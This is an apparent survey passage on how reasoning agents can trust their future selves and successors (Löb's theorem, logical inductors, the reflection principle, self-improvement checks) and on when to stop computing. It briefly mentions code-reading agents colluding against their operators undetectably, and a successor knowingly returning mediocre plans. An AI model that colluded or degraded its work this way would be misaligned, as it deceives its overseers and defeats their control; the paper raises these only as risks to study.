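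Researchers in the same group also found infinite chains of systems. In one of them, every system n contains Peano arithmetic and assumes that system n + 1 is trustworthy, unless some number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in set theory. If set theory is consistent, no such number exists, so an agent using any of the systems can trust the next, and all the systems are consistent. But each system also proves that such a number does exist. The agent could approve successors for ever, but would falsely believe that set theory is inconsistent.

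Another option is to change the logic of belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes logics in which Löb's theorem does not hold, so an agent can believe that its beliefs are true without having to believe every statement. Belief in these logics can't simply mean provability in Peano arithmetic, where Löb's theorem does hold, so they describe a different kind of agent from one that acts only on proofs.

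Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to base all their behavior on proofs, but they studied proofs because they knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning. According to MIRI's summary, the usual model, in which an agent maximizes expected utility, doesn't satisfy the Vingean principle at all.

### Proofs of limited length

A real agent will only look for proofs up to some length. One might hope this removes the obstacle, because for any fixed limit, Peano arithmetic does prove that its proofs within that limit can be trusted. Take a limit of a million symbols and any sentence P. If P has a proof that short, Peano arithmetic proves P. If it has none, Peano arithmetic proves that too, with a proof that checks every string of up to a million symbols. Either way, it proves "if P has a proof of at most a million symbols, then P".

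An agent could check every string of up to N symbols to confirm that none is a proof of a contradiction, but it would then have done the reasoning it meant to postpone and much more. Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that a system can prove the same thing much more briefly, but that the length of this proof must still grow at least as fast as some fixed power of N. An agent that postpones more reasoning therefore needs a longer proof now.

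*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for limited agents. Let p(k) be a claim about a program with an adjustable setting k, and let f(k) be a length limit that grows fast enough with k. Suppose a proof system proves, for all k at once, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. Then the system proves p(k) for every sufficiently large k. Limited agents therefore face much the same obstacle, because the system can give a single proof of trust covering every k only if it can also prove p(k) directly once k is large.

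The theorem can also create trust, as in the game with the endless line of agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program called DupocBot that can read its opponent's code. DupocBot looks for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

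Two copies of DupocBot can cooperate even though each first needs a proof that the other will. Let p(k) be the claim that two copies with proof-length limit k cooperate. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find it and cooperate, so p(k) is true. The proof system can prove this implication for all k, so by Critch's theorem the copies cooperate when k is large enough, without either having to simulate the other.

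Duclaux and colleagues formalized this theory in Lean. Some of their results depend on open questions about how long certain proofs must be, and they state that dependence explicitly in their theorems. The people who run such programs don't always want them to trust each other. *Math for AI safety* warns that agents that can read each other's code could also collude against those people, who might not be able to detect it.

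### Van Fraassen's principle

An agent with credences can treat its later opinion as evidence, much as people treat a good weather forecast, without first proving that the opinion will be right. Bas van Fraassen proposed a strong form of this idea in 1984, which philosophers call the *reflection principle*:

P(A, given that my later credence in A will be x) = x

It follows that the agent's present credence is the average of the credences it might have later, weighted by how likely it thinks each of them is. Suppose the agent expects that by tonight its credence in "the search will succeed" will have moved to either 0.9 or 0.1. It gives these possibilities chances of 1/4 and 3/4. Its credence now should be

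1/4 × 0.9 + 3/4 × 0.1 = 0.30

An agent can be certain that its credence will change without knowing which way to correct it today. By contrast, in an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them that Miss Scarlet is the murderer should already be convinced.

Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book whose bets are placed at different times. Suppose the agent makes the same forecast about tonight, but its credence now is 0.5. A bookie sells it a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the search succeeds, and plans to buy the ticket back tonight for 90 or 10 cents, depending on the agent's credence then. The bookie also buys a second ticket from the agent, which pays 80 cents if tonight's credence is 0.9. The agent gives that a 1/4 chance, so it accepts 20 cents for the ticket.

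If tonight's credence is 0.9, the bookie loses 40 cents on the first ticket and gains 60 cents on the second. If it is 0.1, the bookie gains 40 cents on the first ticket and loses 20 cents on the second. The bookie makes 20 cents in both cases.

William Talbott and David Christensen published counterexamples in 1991. Talbott imagined someone who is eating spaghetti for dinner and knows that in a year they will have forgotten what they ate that evening. Their credence a year later that it was spaghetti will reflect only how often they eat it, and so will be perhaps 10%. The principle would require them to be only 10% sure now, while they are eating it. Christensen imagined a drug that makes people confident that they can fly. Someone who has just swallowed it should expect to become confident soon, but has no reason to think that they will be right.

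The same Dutch book works against both of these people, though neither is unreasonable. Christensen observed that a bookie can also make a guaranteed profit by betting with each member of a married couple whose credences differ, but that doesn't mean the couple must agree about everything. The bookie's profit shows only that two sets of credences differ, and an agent that expects to be impaired has good reason to differ from its later self. The principle is plausible for agents that expect to change their minds only by learning and reasoning well.

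Programs can lose information too. If the planning agent has to free memory this afternoon by deleting its records of a thousand earlier searches, its credence this evening may be worse than its credence now. In that case, it should write down its current credence and keep using it.

A coherent agent that learns only by conditioning on its observations automatically satisfies the principle. But such an agent is already certain of every theorem, so calculating never changes its beliefs. This result doesn't settle whether the principle holds for an agent whose beliefs do change when it calculates.

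### What a logical inductor expects to believe

Garrabrant and colleagues prove two results about an inductor's trust in its future reasoning. Let Aₙ be an efficiently computable list of sentences, and for each day n choose a later day f(n), such as 2n or 10ⁿ. The first result, *no expected net update*, is that as n grows, the inductor's credence in Aₙ on day n approaches its expected value, on day n, for the credence it will have in Aₙ on day f(n).

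That average needs a careful definition, because the inductor may not yet have noticed that its later credence can have only one value. If it were 80% sure that the value will be 0.9 and also 80% sure that it will be 0.7, a weighted sum would come to 1.28. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore average the inductor's credences that the later value will exceed each of a series of evenly spaced thresholds. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, the thresholds could be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The agent is certain that the later credence will exceed 0. It has a credence of 1/4 that the later credence will exceed each of the next eight thresholds, and a credence of 0 that it will exceed the last. The average of these ten numbers is (1 + 8 × 1/4)/10 = 0.30, as before.

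The bookie's two bets suggest why the result holds. If the inductor's credences kept differing by some fixed amount from the average it expected, a trader could place similar bets repeatedly and collect the difference each time.

An agent can satisfy this first result without trusting its later self. Suppose it expects that tonight its credence that the search will succeed will be 0.9 with probability 1/4 or 0.1 with probability 3/4. It regards tonight's number as meaningless, so it is 30% sure that the search will succeed whichever number comes up. Its expected credence tonight is still 0.30, the same as its credence now.

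The second result, *self-trust*, rules this out in the long run. For any threshold p, the inductor has some credence that its later credence in Aₙ will be above p. Its credence that this will happen and that Aₙ is true must be at least p times that credence, apart from an error that shrinks to 0. With a threshold of 0.8, the agent in the example would need a credence of at least 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2 that tonight's credence will be above 0.8 and that the search will succeed. The agent that regards tonight's number as meaningless has a credence of only 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.075.

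A logical inductor may assign a low probability to a claim today. But the probability it assigns today, conditional on its later being more than 95% sure of the claim, will be at least about 95%.

The threshold in this theorem is blurred. A later credence counts as "above p" to a degree that rises smoothly from 0 at p to 1 slightly above p, and the width of the blur shrinks to 0 over time. Without the blur, the theorem would be false. Let Yₙ be equivalent to "my credence in Yₙ on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If that later credence is 0.5 or higher, Yₙ is false. An inductor that learned its later credence would be at least 0.5 should therefore reject Yₙ rather than become 50% sure of it, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it does.

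The inductor expects its later credence in Yₙ to be extremely close to 0.5, and a blurred threshold can't separate values just below 0.5 from values just above it. If the inductor supposes that the later credence will be very close to 0.5, it assigns Yₙ a probability of roughly 0.5, but if it supposes that the credence will be exactly 0.5, it assigns a probability close to 0. Van Fraassen's principle uses exact values and would wrongly give 0.5 in the second case. The inductor trusts its later credences about ordinary claims, but it can already tell that no credence it later assigns to a paradoxical sentence will be right.

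### Trusting other systems

Garrabrant and colleagues' inductor also avoids the descending chain of systems. An inductor that learns from the theorems of Peano arithmetic comes to doubt that a search for a contradiction in that system will succeed within any computable time limit, as it does with other searches that never end. If set theory, a stronger system, is consistent, the inductor learns to trust it in the same way. It learns this trust from experience, as people do, and can extend it to stronger systems as well as weaker ones.

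A reasoner that assumed every system to be consistent until someone found a contradiction would do equally well on this test. The inductor does better than this reasoner on inconsistent systems. Given an efficiently computable list of them, it learns to distrust the nth system by day n, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long for it to find.

This confidence never covers all proofs at once, because "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is independent of Peano arithmetic. A consistent system can also have false axioms. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". A successor that reasoned in this system would never contradict itself, but it would wait forever for a search for a Peano arithmetic proof of "0 = 1" to succeed.

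### What the theorems assume

Like logical induction's other guarantees, both results hold only in the long run, so an agent that plans to act on tonight's credence has no guarantee that this credence will be reliable.

The theorems also concern a single program that keeps running correctly and keeps receiving theorems from the same deductive process. The spaghetti and drug cases can't arise for such a program, because its later credences are outputs of a calculation that arithmetic describes exactly. An agent on a real machine has to estimate how likely it is that the number it finds tonight will come from that calculation.

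Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that a fault will make the machine print 0.9 tonight, whatever the facts are. Otherwise it expects 0.9 or 0.1 with chances of 1/4 and 3/4, as before. The chance of a genuine 0.9 is then 0.95 × 1/4 = 0.2375, and the chance of a false one is 0.05. A genuine 0.9 is right 90% of the time, but a false one tells the agent nothing, so its credence in that case stays at 0.30. If the machine prints 0.9, the agent's credence should be

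(0.2375 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.30)/(0.2375 + 0.05) ≈ 0.80

A small chance of a fault lowers the credence by ten percentage points because high forecasts were already rare. The correction depends on an empirical estimate of how often the machine goes wrong, which no theorem about the program can supply.

### From later beliefs to later actions

An agent may be confident that its later beliefs will be accurate and still expect to act badly on them. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes an agent that chooses between a green button and a red one. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

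Suppose the agent considers one choice at a time and assigns probability q to pressing green in the other round. It expects to earn 10q dollars from green and 5(1 − q) dollars from red, so it presses red if q is less than 1/3. If it presses red in both rounds, its beliefs about itself are accurate, but it earns $5 instead of $10. An earlier self that knew this would want to reprogram it.

For this reason, Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of actions. One agent trusts another, or its own later self, if it would not prefer to change the other's actions even when it could. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them never wants to change them, so they repeat over time like the pattern on a tiled floor.

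One theorem is that an agent tiles if it chooses its responses to all possible situations at once, as long as its payoffs depend only on what it does and not on how it decides. But its later selves have nothing left to work out, so it never has to trust new reasoning. A second theorem concerns an agent that decides each case as it comes up. All it knows about its later choice is that it will pick the action with the highest expected value.

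The second theorem is closer to the planning agent's position, but it needs strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one later choice, and there must be no coordination problems like the one with the buttons. The agent must also either know or overestimate how good its best later action will be, without knowing which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that this assumption comes close to violating the Vingean principle.

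Logical induction gives an agent reasonable beliefs about its own calculations, but Demski and colleagues explain why it can't yet replace these assumptions. Their agents choose the action that they would have wanted to commit to at the outset. A logical inductor's earliest credences can be almost anything, so the commitments it would choose then are a poor guide. Such an agent also has to consider every belief state it might later be in, but a sentence that lists all of an inductor's credences on some day is longer than any sentence to which the inductor assigns a credence on that day. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some extra conditions would overcome these problems, but they haven't proved it.

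*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles, the imaginary devices that may answer some questions at random, to address an agent's later actions. It constructs an agent that predicts its own choices and has consistent beliefs about its own policy.

None of these results gives an agent a reason to trust a successor with different goals. A new version of the planning agent might care more about speed than about the quality of its plans, and so return a plan it knows is mediocre.

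### Testing a successor first

An agent that can't prove that a new version of itself is better might use an automatic check to decide whether to install it. Moser, Frolov and colleagues show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) that no such check can be right about every candidate. In their simplest case, a program is good if it stops and prints 1 on a certain input, and the agent's current program prints 0. As in the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, they construct a candidate that runs the check on its own code, then prints 0 if the check accepts it and 1 if the check rejects it. A check that always reaches a verdict therefore either accepts a candidate that is no improvement or rejects one that is.

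Moser and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to weaker requirements. It holds for a program that only has to find one improvement on a list whenever the list contains one, and for a randomized check that may be wrong up to a third of the time. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) contains a related result that no algorithm can determine from a system's current safety certification whether it will still be safe after it next modifies itself.

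If the agent accepts a candidate only when it finds a proof of improvement, and its proofs are sound, it will never approve a bad candidate, but it will reject more good ones. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) drops full certification because of the Löbian obstacle, and requires only that a self-improving system approximately trust its successor for a limited period.

Moser and colleagues find that a time limit makes the problem solvable in a narrower sense. An agent with a finite list of candidates can score each one by how it performs within a fixed running time and reliably pick one that scores higher than the current program. But they also construct a series of updates in which each new version scores higher on this limited test even though it is worse than the one before.

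The planning agent could drift in this way if it always used the same test problems. Each new search routine might solve one more of them within the time limit but fail on two more that the test left out. Fresh test problems for every update would probably reveal this decline, but not a fault that appears only after the time limit.

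## When should an agent stop computing and act?

An agent that fully trusts its later reasoning may still do better to act without it, because reasoning takes time. In standard decision theory, the best action is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The theory does not account for the work needed to find that action.

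*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) illustrates the problem with a game. A player sees a random odd number and can either say whether it is prime or pass. A correct answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and passing pays $1. Under traditional game theory, the player should work out the answer however long the number is. Most people would pass once the number was long enough, because the calculation would take more effort than the extra dollar is worth.

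### Settling for good enough

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people and firms with limited time *satisfice*, meaning they set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it instead of looking for the best one. Someone can tell whether a plan is good enough by examining that plan alone, without comparing it with all the others as they would to confirm that it is the best. The planning agent could never finish that comparison, because its list of candidates is endless.

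In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), Ortega, Braun and colleagues simulated a version of satisficing in which an agent examines options in random order from a set of a million. The effort required depends on how common good options are and how demanding the agent is, but not on the total number of options.

An agent can sometimes calculate its best aspiration level. Suppose a plan's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and examining each plan subtracts 0.2 from the agent's final result. If the agent already has a plan worth x, the next one is better with probability (10 − x)/10, and when it is better, the average improvement is (10 − x)/2. The expected improvement is the product of these, (10 − x)²/20, which equals 0.2 when x is 8. The agent should therefore take the first plan worth at least 8. If examining a plan subtracted only 0.05, the agent should wait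 for a plan worth at least 9.

This calculation requires the agent to know how good plans tend to be. If it sets its level too high, or if no acceptable plan exists, it will search forever. Simon thought people lower their aspirations when satisfactory options are hard to find, but that leaves open how quickly they should lower them.

### The value of a computation

I. J. Good wrote in 1952 that calculation takes time and effort, and that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred" (quoted in Halpern and Pass, 2011, *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*). He later used the term "type II rationality" for maximizing expected utility while taking into account the time and effort of deliberation. Savage's 1967 complaint about remote digits of pi was a request for such a theory.

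Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's 1991 book *Do the Right Thing* develops a detailed theory of *metareasoning*, or reasoning about which computations to run and when to stop. They treat a computation as an action that takes time and whose only benefit is a better choice later.

Let b stand for the agent's current beliefs, and V(b) for the expected utility of the action that looks best given those beliefs. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives Russell and Wefald's definition of the *value of computation*, which we can write as

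VOC(c, b) = E[V(b′)] − V(b) − E[cost]

Here b′ stands for the beliefs the agent will have when it acts, if it runs computation c now and continues in the best possible way. The cost covers c and any computations that follow it, and E is the average over the results the agent considers possible. The agent should run the computation with the highest value, and act when no computation has a positive value. A computation that can't affect the agent's choice, even together with later ones, is never worth running.

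The formula is easiest to apply to algorithms that can stop at any time and give better answers the longer they run. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, consider a doctor who needs a diagnosis from such an algorithm while the patient's condition gets worse. After t seconds the answer is worth 1 − e^(−kt), and each second of delay costs c. The answer gains value at a rate of ke^(−kt), which falls over time. The doctor should stop waiting when this rate has fallen to c, at

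t = ln(k/c)/k

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the agent should stop computing after 9.16 seconds. If each second of delay loses twice as much value, the stopping time drops to 2.23 seconds, and the value of the answer minus the loss from delay falls from 0.23 to 0.02.

### Looking one step ahead

To calculate the value of a computation exactly, an agent has to consider every computation that might follow it. A common shortcut is to assume that the agent will act immediately after the next one. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used this shortcut in a program for the board game Othello. The program easily beat a standard search program that evaluated positions in the same way, and examined significantly fewer positions. But they showed that the assumption does not always hold.

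Suppose the agent has a fallback worth 4 and a risky plan that is worth 10 if it passes two checks and 0 otherwise. Running each check reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2, and the plan passes each with probability 1/3, independently of the other.

- If the agent runs one check and the plan fails, the plan is worth 0 and the agent uses the fallback.
- If the plan passes, its expected value rises to 10/3, or about 3.3. This is still less than 4, so the agent again uses the fallback.

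The first check can't change the decision by itself, so an agent that looks only one step ahead values it at −0.2 and stops. But an agent that runs the second check whenever the plan passes the first has a 1/9 chance of gaining 6, which is worth 0.67 on average. It runs 4/3 checks on average, which subtracts 0.27 and leaves a net value of about 0.40.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, treat the whole process as a sequential decision problem. At each point the agent either runs another computation, at some loss of utility, or stops and takes the action that then looks best. They prove that the best policy continues whenever the one-step rule does, so the rule can stop too early but never too late. They also prove that stopping is right if the one-step rule would stop now and in every situation the agent could still reach. In the example, this condition fails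 because the second check is worth 1.8 once the plan has passed the first.

Hay and colleagues also show that the best policy runs, on average, no more computations than the expected gain from knowing everything divided by the utility lost per computation. The number in any single run may still have no fixed maximum. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the second action to learn which rate is correct. After equal numbers of successes and failures, it has the same beliefs it started with, so if the first simulation was worth running, the next one is too.

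By contrast, if the agent initially considers every success rate for the second action equally likely, the best policy has a maximum number of simulations. When each simulation reduces the agent's payoff by a thousandth of the value of a success, the best policy never runs more than 247.

The agent also has to choose which computation to run, and it can't do this by scoring each one separately. In another of Hay and colleagues' examples, plan A is worth 1.5 or −1.5 and plan B is worth 1.75 or 0.25, with equal probability in each case. The agent can learn either plan's value, but doing so subtracts 0.2 from its total. If its fallback is worth 0, it should investigate A first, because it would still choose B after learning that B is worth only 0.25. If the fallback is worth 1, it should investigate B first, because it would switch to the fallback if B turned out to be worth 0.25.

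Their compromise is a rule that considers any number of computations ahead, but only computations about a single action. It did much better than the one-step rule in simulated choices among 25 actions. They also tested a rougher estimate of the value of computation in the board game Go. Their program stopped simulating games when another simulation was unlikely to improve its move, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of games on a small board against a version that used a standard method.

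### How long to wait for the search

The planning agent's search returns nothing until it finds a plan, so the agent can't watch an answer improve. Suppose a plan from the search is worth 10, the rule of thumb is worth 4, and each hour of waiting reduces the payoff by 1. The agent starts with credence p that the search will ever halt. If it does halt, its running time is exponential with a mean of one hour, so the chance that it is still running after t hours is e^(−t). This means that if a search that will eventually halt is still running after three hours, it is as likely to finish in the next minute as it was at the start.

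As before, the agent's credence that the routine halts falls while it waits. After t hours without a plan, it should be

p(t) = pe^(−t) / (pe^(−t) + 1 − p)

Over the next short interval of length d, the routine finishes with probability of about p(t) × d. Finishing gains the agent 10 − 4 = 6, and waiting costs it d. It should therefore keep waiting as long as 6p(t) is greater than 1, and stop when p(t) falls to 1/6. At that point the odds that the routine halts are 1 to 5:

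pe^(−t) / (1 − p) = 1/5

Solving for t gives the stopping time:

t = ln(5p / (1 − p))

This is about 2.0 hours for p = 0.6 and 3.8 hours for p = 0.9. If p is 1/6 or less, the agent shouldn't wait.

| Hours without a plan | Credence in halting, starting from 60% | Credence in halting, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 90% |
| 1 | 36% | 77% |
| 2 | 17% | 55% |
| 3 | 7% | 31% |
| 4 | 3% | 14% |

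Looking only a moment ahead is safe in this derivation because the agent's credence can only fall while it waits, so once waiting stops being worthwhile, it never becomes worthwhile again. The rule would fail if the routine needed half an hour to load its data, because the chance of finishing in the first minute would be zero and the agent would give up immediately.

We can check the result by working out what each possible time limit earns. An agent that gives up after T hours gets, on average,

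4 + 5p(1 − e^(−T)) − (1 − p)T

The 5 is the gain of 6 minus the loss from waiting for a routine that does halt, and the last term is the loss from waiting for one that doesn't. For p = 0.6, the best time limit earns 5.79, compared with 4 for not waiting. Giving up after one hour earns 5.50, and giving up after four hours earns 5.35, so the agent loses little if its time limit is somewhat wrong. If it never gave up, its average loss would be unbounded.

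### Heavy-tailed running times

Many searches have *heavy-tailed* running times, meaning most runs are short but a few are extremely long. For example, suppose the chance that a halting routine is still running after t hours is 1/(1 + t)². Its mean running time is one hour. But if it is still running after t hours, an agent that is certain it will halt should expect it to need another 1 + t hours, so the expected remaining time grows as the routine runs.

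The agent should again stop when the chance of finishing per hour, multiplied by 6, falls to 1. Its time limits are now shorter.

| Initial credence in halting | Time limit, exponential | Time limit, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 90% | 3.8 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 100% | none | 11 hours |

If running times are exponentially distributed, the agent gives up only when it doubts that the routine will halt, but if they are heavy-tailed, it may give up while it still thinks the routine has a good chance of halting, because the wait is likely to be too long. In the heavy-tailed case, an agent that starts out 90% confident that the routine will halt is still 34% confident when it gives up, and an agent that is certain the routine will halt gives up after 11 hours.

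That last agent may give up 11 for a search that could improve its result by only 6. Hay and colleagues warn against the natural idea that an agent should never give up more to make a decision than the decision is worth. The agent can't recover what it lost in the first ten hours, and at each moment up to the eleventh hour, the expected benefit of waiting a little longer outweighs the further loss.

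If a search makes random choices, and some runs take long because of unlucky early choices, the agent can also start again. With the heavy-tailed distribution above, restarting after every hour without success would cut the average time to success from 60 minutes to 40. Restarting makes no difference with exponential running times. It also doesn't help if the search takes long because the problem is hard, or if it checks the same candidates in the same order every time.

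The right time limit depends on how common very long runs are, and the agent's one-hour records can't show that.

### Choosing a program

Type II rationality requires an agent to choose the best possible computations for each decision. Russell and Subramanian object in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that this choice also takes computation and is often harder than the original problem. A chess program that tried to find the ideal set of moves to analyse would run out of time before analysing any.

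They propose judging whole programs instead. An agent has *bounded optimality* if it runs the program l that maximizes

V(l, M, E)

where V is the expected utility of running l on machine M in the kind of environment E that the agent will face. The maximum is over all the programs that M can run. If a program spends time deciding what to think about, it acts later, so V already includes the cost of metareasoning.

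If a machine can run only finitely many programs, at least one of them meets this standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power 2²⁶ programs, and at least one of those would get the best average result in chess tournaments, but Russell and Subramanian admit they don't know which.

Researchers have found the best program for simple agents that have a fixed set of procedures with known running times and average results. With a known deadline, such an agent should run the best procedure that will finish in time. If each second of delay reduces the value of the result by the same amount, it should run the procedure whose result is worth the most after subtracting that loss. If the deadline is uncertain, it may do better to run several procedures in sequence, starting with a quick, rough one. In a simulated mail sorter that had to read each address before the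 next letter arrived, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network at the most productive speed.

Russell and Subramanian also describe a program for an agent that doesn't know how its deadlines are distributed. It runs the best procedure for a limit of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. On a machine four times as fast, this does at least as well as a program designed for the actual distribution. One factor of two makes up for the time spent on earlier, shorter attempts, and the other makes up for the gap between one time limit and the next. The agent must still be able to tell when the deadline has arrived.

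Halpern and Pass also have the agent choose a program, but they charge it for computation instead of fixing its machine. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) traces the two approaches to the game theorists Ariel Rubinstein, who charged players for complexity, and Abraham Neyman, who limited what they could compute. In Halpern and Pass's model, the expected utility of a program M is

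the sum over all states s of P(s) × u(s, M's output in s, M's cost in s)

Some of these states are logically impossible. If the agent doesn't know whether a number is prime, or how long a program will run, the model includes a state for each answer. These states are similar to Hacking's personally possible worlds.

This lets Halpern and Pass value information that only makes a calculation easier. Suppose a safe contains a secret worth $1 million, its combination is 40 binary digits long, and the agent has time to try 2²⁰ combinations. Its chance of opening the safe is about one in a million, so its search is worth about 95 cents. If someone tells it the first 20 digits, it can try every remaining combination and is sure to succeed. But the usual formula for the value of information gives those digits a value of zero, because they contain no information about the secret itself.

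### Where the numbers come from

All these theories cover how an agent should use its credences about computations, but not how it should form them. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that they assume an agent can assign a probability to a claim such as "this program will halt in 10,000 steps", and that calculating this probability may itself take a lot of computation. The planning agent can estimate p from the routine's code and its records of earlier searches. A logical inductor could in principle provide a credence too, but nobody can direct its computation to this one question. The agent also has to know what its options are worth, which it may have to learn by trying them.

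A precise stopping formula is of little use to an agent that doesn't know roughly how often its searches succeed. In the waiting problem, suppose the agent believes that 90% of searches like this one halt, so it waits up to 3.8 hours. If the true share is 60%, it gets 5.41 on average instead of 5.79. But if the true share is 10%, it gets only 1.06, when it could have had 4 by never waiting.

### Thinking about thinking

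The other difficulty is a regress. To decide whether to keep computing, the agent has to estimate the value of computing, which itself takes computation. It could first consider whether that estimate is worth making, but this would take computation too, and so on. Many theories avoid the regress by ignoring some of the thinking involved. Halpern and Pass don't count the computation an agent needs to find the best program. MacFie assumes an analyst who can always work out how good a method of assigning credences is, and says that modelling the analyst's own uncertainty would create a regress.

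One reply is to do the higher-level thinking in advance. Horvitz and Breese's doctor doesn't have to reason about reasoning at the bedside, because someone has already derived the formula for the stopping time. Applying the formula takes a small, fixed amount of time, 0.01 seconds in their example, which they include in the total time. The planning agent can use ln(5p/(1 − p)) in the same way. If a rule takes 100 hours to work out and saves six minutes per search, it saves as much time as it took to derive after 1,000 searches.

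Horvitz and Breese also consider agents that spend time planning a more efficient way to solve a problem before starting on it. If such an agent needs a complete answer as soon as possible, it should keep planning as long as each extra second of planning saves more than a second of solving. For several simple kinds of problem, they derive in advance the best way to divide time between planning and solving, so applying it takes little computation.

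An agent can also learn a stopping rule from experience. Russell and Subramanian prove that small errors in what it learns cause only a limited loss in performance. If each procedure it learns is within 0.02 of the best one with the same running time, and its estimates of the procedures' quality are within 0.01 of the truth, then the program it builds is at most 0.04 worse than the best possible one. The proof assumes that the problems keep coming from the same distribution, and that the agent already knows the running times and how its deadlines are distributed.

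Some recent work applies this theory to language models, which often reason at length before they answer. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking in these models as a failure of metareasoning, since further reasoning is worthwhile only while its expected benefit outweighs the time and computation it takes. It proposes a separate controller that reassesses this while the model is working, instead of fixing the amount of reasoning beforehand. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) also starts from bounded optimality and the value of computation, and addresses how a model should divide its time when the request is still changing.

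Bounded optimality avoids the endless regress of justifications because an agent can run the best program for its machine without having proved that it is the best, or even having considered the question. Its designer may have found the program by trial and error. But finding the program is still a hard problem for the designer, and bounded optimality doesn't help an agent that has to choose its own methods.

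Halpern and Pass suggest a model in which an agent starts with a few programs whose behaviour and running times it understands well. One of its options is to think, which may produce more programs or better estimates for those it already has, and it can stop thinking and act at any time. The agent only has to choose the best of the options it has found so far. Halpern and Pass leave open what counts as best when the agent doesn't yet have a credence for every relevant claim.

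## How should an agent choose when the payoffs depend on unproved facts or on its own choice?

An agent that has stopped computing still has to choose, often without knowing what its options are worth. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) begins with a choice between a bet that pays the value (0 or 1) of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi and a certain payoff of 0.6. Standard decision theory assumes logical omniscience, so it prescribes only calculating the digit, then taking the bet if the digit is 1 and the 0.6 otherwise. Almost certainly, no real agent can calculate that digit, but it seems obvious that an agent with no way of predicting it should take the 0.6.

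A logical inductor appears to give this answer easily. If the agent's credence that the digit is 1 is about one half, the bet is worth about 0.5, which is less than 0.6. Multiplying credences by payoffs works here because the digit is the same whatever the agent does. This method can fail badly when the payoffs depend on the agent's choice, because the agent then needs to know what would happen if it took an action it will not take. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore define good choices by the rewards the agent actually receives.

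### Estimates, promises and tests

Their agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each round it sees the options, chooses one, states an estimate from 0 to 1 of the reward it will get, and then receives the reward. The theory does not define a reward for the options the agent did not take.

The agent has to consider a set of *hypotheses*, which are efficient programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward for taking it. It is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

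- It does not overestimate. If we add up its estimates minus its rewards over the first T rounds and divide by T, any excess above 0 must vanish as T grows.
- It has a reason for every rejection that it keeps repeating. The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If it does so in infinitely many rounds, it must also test the hypothesis infinitely often, by taking the option that the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's record is the total, over the tests so far, of the reward minus the promise. Over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record must fall towards minus infinity.

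Either condition alone would be trivial to meet, since an agent could avoid overestimating by always estimating 0 and avoid rejecting anything by always estimating 1.

To see what they require together, suppose that in round t the agent chooses between a payoff equal to digit number 2ᵗ of pi and a sure amount x, which changes from round to round. Suppose also that the agent cannot predict these digits better than chance.

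1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly x. It keeps every promise, so its record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round onwards, the agent's estimate is at least x.
2. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. The digit pays 0.5 on average in the tests, so the record would rise by about 0.01 per test. The agent can therefore reject this hypothesis only finitely often too, and its estimate is eventually at least 0.49. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.
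3. In the long run, the estimate is therefore at least the larger of x and 0.5. Because the agent does not overestimate, its average reward has to be that high as well. It can earn this much only by taking the digit when x is below 0.5 and the sure amount when x is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

If x is always 0.6, the agent settles on taking it. It can safely reject a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.9, because each test lowers that hypothesis's record by about 0.4. The agent also loses about 0.1 on each test, but it can test so rarely that its average loss goes to 0.

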